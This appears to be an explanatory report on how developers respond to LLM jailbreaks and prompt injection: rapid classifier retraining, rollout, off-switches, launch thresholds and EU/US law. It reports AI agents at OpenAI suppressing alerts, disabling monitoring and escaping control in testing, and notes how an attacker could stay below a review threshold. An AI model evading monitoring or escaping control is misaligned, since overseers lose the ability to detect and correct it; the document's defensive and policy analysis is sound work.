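Retraining a large model after every new jailbreak would take too long, so developers often fix the smaller classifier that screens its input. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether one example of a new jailbreak is enough to fix the classifier.

The researchers used six known techniques, including ciphers and conversations that approach a forbidden subject gradually. For each technique, they gave a language model a successful example and had it generate up to 1,000 imitations that applied the same trick to other harmful requests. They then trained a classifier on these imitations and on harmless prompts.

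Averaged over three target models, the attack success rate fell by 99.6% for techniques the classifier had been trained on and by 93.6% for variants it had not, such as a request in Morse code instead of a simple letter-shifting cipher. After retraining with only the original examples, attacks of both kinds still succeeded 12% of the time, compared with about 1.3% with the full set of imitations. The classifier's refusal rate for harmless requests rose only slightly.

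Peng and colleagues chose the variants in advance, so nobody revised an attack to beat the retrained classifier. The experiment therefore measures how well a first repair works, not how long it lasts. They also assumed the developer could recognise a harmful answer after the model gave it, so at least one attacker succeeds before any repair begins. They accept that this is inadequate if a single answer could cause great harm. Rapid response suits misuse that takes many exchanges, because the developer may close the gap before the attacker finishes.

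Later systems automate more of the cycle. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) retrains a classifier on requests that look unlike its training data. It reached its best performance against a new jailbreak after a median of two updates, compared with four for Meta's Llama Guard. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) searches for newly published attacks at an interval the operator chooses, such as weekly or monthly. It favours popular datasets, so it should be better at catching up with well-known jailbreaks than at stopping very recent ones.

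The best evidence from a live product comes from Sangfor, a Chinese technology company. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Sangfor's classifier learns about a new threat.

1. Sangfor's security team confirms the threat and collects at least 30 examples. This takes about two hours of human work.
2. Language models write about 4,000 harmful and harmless examples in five hours.
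3. Another program checks the examples and keeps mainly those that the current classifier gets wrong or is unsure about. This takes three hours.
4. Training takes six hours, and some rounds need eight more to correct remaining mistakes.

The whole process takes 16–24 hours, compared with 40–90 when people did most of it. From April to June 2026, Sangfor faced 15 new threats and closed 14 of them this way. The exception was an attack in a language with few speakers, which the models could not imitate well. At Sangfor's previous pace of three or four a month, closing 14 would have taken four or five months.

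The repairs also reduced false alarms. Before retraining, the classifier caught 97% of harmful requests disguised as role-play but also blocked 67% of harmless role-play. Afterwards it caught 98% of the harmful requests and blocked under 2% of the harmless ones. For requests for help to gamble, its catch rate rose from 43% to 99% and its false alarm rate fell from 18% to 1.5%. A quick repair doesn't have to inconvenience honest users as much as Anthropic's repair of Fable 5 did.

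Sangfor's staff co-wrote the study, and the tests did not include attackers who adapted to the new classifier. Three of the six threats examined in detail were forbidden topics, such as gambling, rather than attack techniques. The 16 hours also begin only after somebody has noticed the threat. Sangfor looks for unfamiliar topics by grouping conversations that differ from its training data, but people review a group only once it has 30 conversations. An attacker who succeeds after 20 attempts could stay below that threshold.

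Sangfor could save a little time by letting the system start retraining without human confirmation. It chose not to, because an attacker could then send misleading requests and teach the classifier to ignore a real attack.

### Getting the repair to users

Even when a developer hosts its model, a fix may not reach every user, because companies often adapt a model and run their own copies. Musser, Spring and colleagues warn in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) that a fix to the central model may not work on those copies. Retraining may also be expensive and make the model worse at ordinary tasks. They therefore expected some operators to knowingly keep flawed systems online and try to limit the damage instead.

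For software on users' own machines, automatic updates can reach people who would otherwise never install a repair. But a faulty update also reaches everyone. In July 2024, an automatic update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Developers can limit such damage by sending an update to a small share of users first, although everyone else then stays exposed for longer.

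A developer also needs a way to undo a bad repair. Sangfor trains every version of its classifier from the same starting model, so it can discard a failed version without carrying its mistakes into the next one. It automatically releases only versions that score at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and lose no more than 5 points on any earlier threat, and people take over after two failed attempts.

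An operator can turn off the affected feature instead of going back to an earlier version, which would reopen whatever flaw the update was meant to close. If attackers find a way to make the email assistant leak files, its operator can turn off outgoing messages and leave the summaries running. In the worked example, doing so on the day of discovery would eliminate the 2 million user-days of exposure during repair. For the installed program, it would also protect people who never update, if the program checks with the developer's server that the feature is still allowed. The developer has to build the off switch before launch and secure it, because an attacker who controlled it could disable the product for everyone.

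### Stages, and when to stop

A developer that widens access in stages has fewer users to protect while it looks for flaws, but very small stages may reveal little. Suppose attacks would reach 1 in 10,000 users each month. A month-long trial with 1,000 users would have about a 10% chance of including a victim. A trial with 50,000 users would have five victims on average, which may be enough to expose the problem, while a launch to 5 million would have 500. Criminals may also ignore a product until it becomes popular, as they did with OpenClaw, so a trial without attacks is weak evidence that the next stage will be safe.

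The developer should decide before launch what would make it stop, since it will be harder to do so once customers are waiting. The thresholds are matters of judgement, but for the email assistant they might look like this:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| One confirmed theft of a private file | Admit no new users until the developer knows how it happened |
| A working injection becomes public | Turn off outgoing messages until a repair passes its tests |
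| The repair blocks much more harmless email | Return to the previous version and keep outgoing messages off |
| Monitoring stops working | Pause the assistant, because a lack of alerts no longer means anything |

Monitoring can fail in unexpected ways. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

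A developer could base its response to a jailbreak on a severity scale, such as the one Anthropic has drafted. Thefts by prompt injection need their own thresholds, because a single hidden message may reach thousands of people before anyone rates its severity.

### What the law requires

Most of these measures cost the developer money, while much of the harm falls on users or other people. A company with a reputation to protect still has some reason to act quickly, but less if customers never learn about the attack. Laws can give developers more reason to act.

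The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software sold in the EU, from baby monitors to apps. Since 11 September 2026, the Act has required manufacturers to report "actively exploited" vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, sets out the deadlines.

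| Report | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware of the problem |
| Fuller notification with a first assessment | 72 hours after it becomes aware |
| Final report on a vulnerability | 14 days after a repair or other corrective measure is available |
| Final report on a severe incident | One month after the 72-hour notification |

The reports go to ENISA and national response teams, not to the public. A vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission (Brombach, 2026, *CRA Reporting*), so a researcher's demonstration is not enough. The fake-click flaw in Claude for Chrome would not have qualified on the public evidence, even though it stayed open for weeks.

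From 11 December 2027, the Act also requires manufacturers to fix vulnerabilities without delay and provide free security updates, normally for at least five years. Where appropriate, products must install these updates automatically unless the user opts out. This could greatly reduce the exposure caused by people who never update. But the Act covers online services mainly when they form part of a product, so it may not apply to an assistant that people use only through a website. It also largely exempts free software that nobody sells.

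The EU's AI Act adds security requirements for two groups of systems. One group is high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 15 requires these to resist attempts to alter their behaviour, including poisoned training data and deceptive inputs. This requirement was originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to as late as December 2027 for most high-risk systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

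Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing, protect the models against theft and other attacks, and report serious incidents. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. An ordinary email assistant isn't high-risk under the Act, so these rules may cover the model inside it but not the permissions its operator gives it.

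The United States has relied more on cooperation. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse within 30 days. Companies can use it voluntarily to coordinate searches for software flaws, check the findings and distribute patches. If it works, it could spare volunteer maintainers some of the duplicate reports that AI tools produce.

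The order also told agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The order ruled out using the scheme to create mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the government used export controls to take Fable 5 offline, so developers could not safely assume that it would rely only on voluntary cooperation.

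### California against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models in a flawed environment, without proper oversight, despite knowing the models were dangerous. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. No court has ruled on these claims.

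Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the state's complaint, OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to the report.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI company had identified. He said that since the attack OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions.

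California wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the fines would total $400,000, and the court order would matter much more to a company of OpenAI's size. The fines could be far higher if the court counted violations by the number of people misled.

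The suit concerns harm caused during testing, so delaying a product's release would not have prevented it. The suit is still relevant to the discovery stage, because a developer that may have to pay for harm to outsiders has more reason to notice when its agents escape.

### Do liability and deadlines speed up repairs?

Supporters of liability argue that the developer is usually best placed to shorten exposure and should therefore bear the cost of leaving a flaw open. Hugging Face, for example, had no contract that let it inspect OpenAI's tests, and the recipient of a malicious email can't retrain the assistant that reads it. A deadline, such as the 90-day rule for disclosing software flaws, can make a vendor hurry.

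Critics reply that reporting takes time away from repairs. Doc McConnell of the security company Finite State told The IT Nerd that many companies would struggle to work out within hours whether a flaw affected their products and whether anyone was exploiting it (*In just 20 days, manufacturers face EU's new vulnerability reporting mandates*, 2026). Many lack an accurate list of the software their products contain. Finite State stands to gain from such worries, but the difficulty is real. It also supports the deadline, because a company that can't tell which of its products are affected can't repair them quickly.

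The EU rules limit the burden by requiring only a brief warning on the first day and a final report after a repair is available. A fixed deadline for the repair itself would be riskier, because a developer could meet it with an incomplete patch or a classifier that blocks a lot of harmless work.

Reporting can also create a new target. While the Act was still a draft, dozens of security specialists warned in an open letter that government agencies would hold details of unpatched flaws. An intruder, or an intelligence service with access, could use those details. ENISA notes that authorities may delay sharing a report in exceptional circumstances, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

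Poorly designed liability could even slow discovery. The EU's reporting deadline runs from when a manufacturer becomes aware of an attack, so a company that doesn't look for attacks has less to report. Published research can also become evidence in lawsuits. Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's report about disabled monitoring and a company paper finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. If developers conclude that candour leads to lawsuits, they may publish less. Courts and regulators could counter this by setting lower penalties for companies that disclose problems promptly and higher ones for those that conceal them.

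Legal duties also tend to favour large firms. If compliance costs $500,000 a year, that is 0.005% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue and 10% for a start-up with $5 million. The Cyber Resilience Act partly offsets this by exempting small companies from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline. Duties to provide updates also favour developers that host their models over those that publish the weights.

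A narrower rule would avoid some of these problems by making a developer liable only if it knew of a serious flaw, could have defended against it and left it open. A small company that promptly repaired an unforeseen flaw would face little risk of liability. But the rule would also have to require monitoring, or a developer could escape liability by making sure it never learned of flaws.
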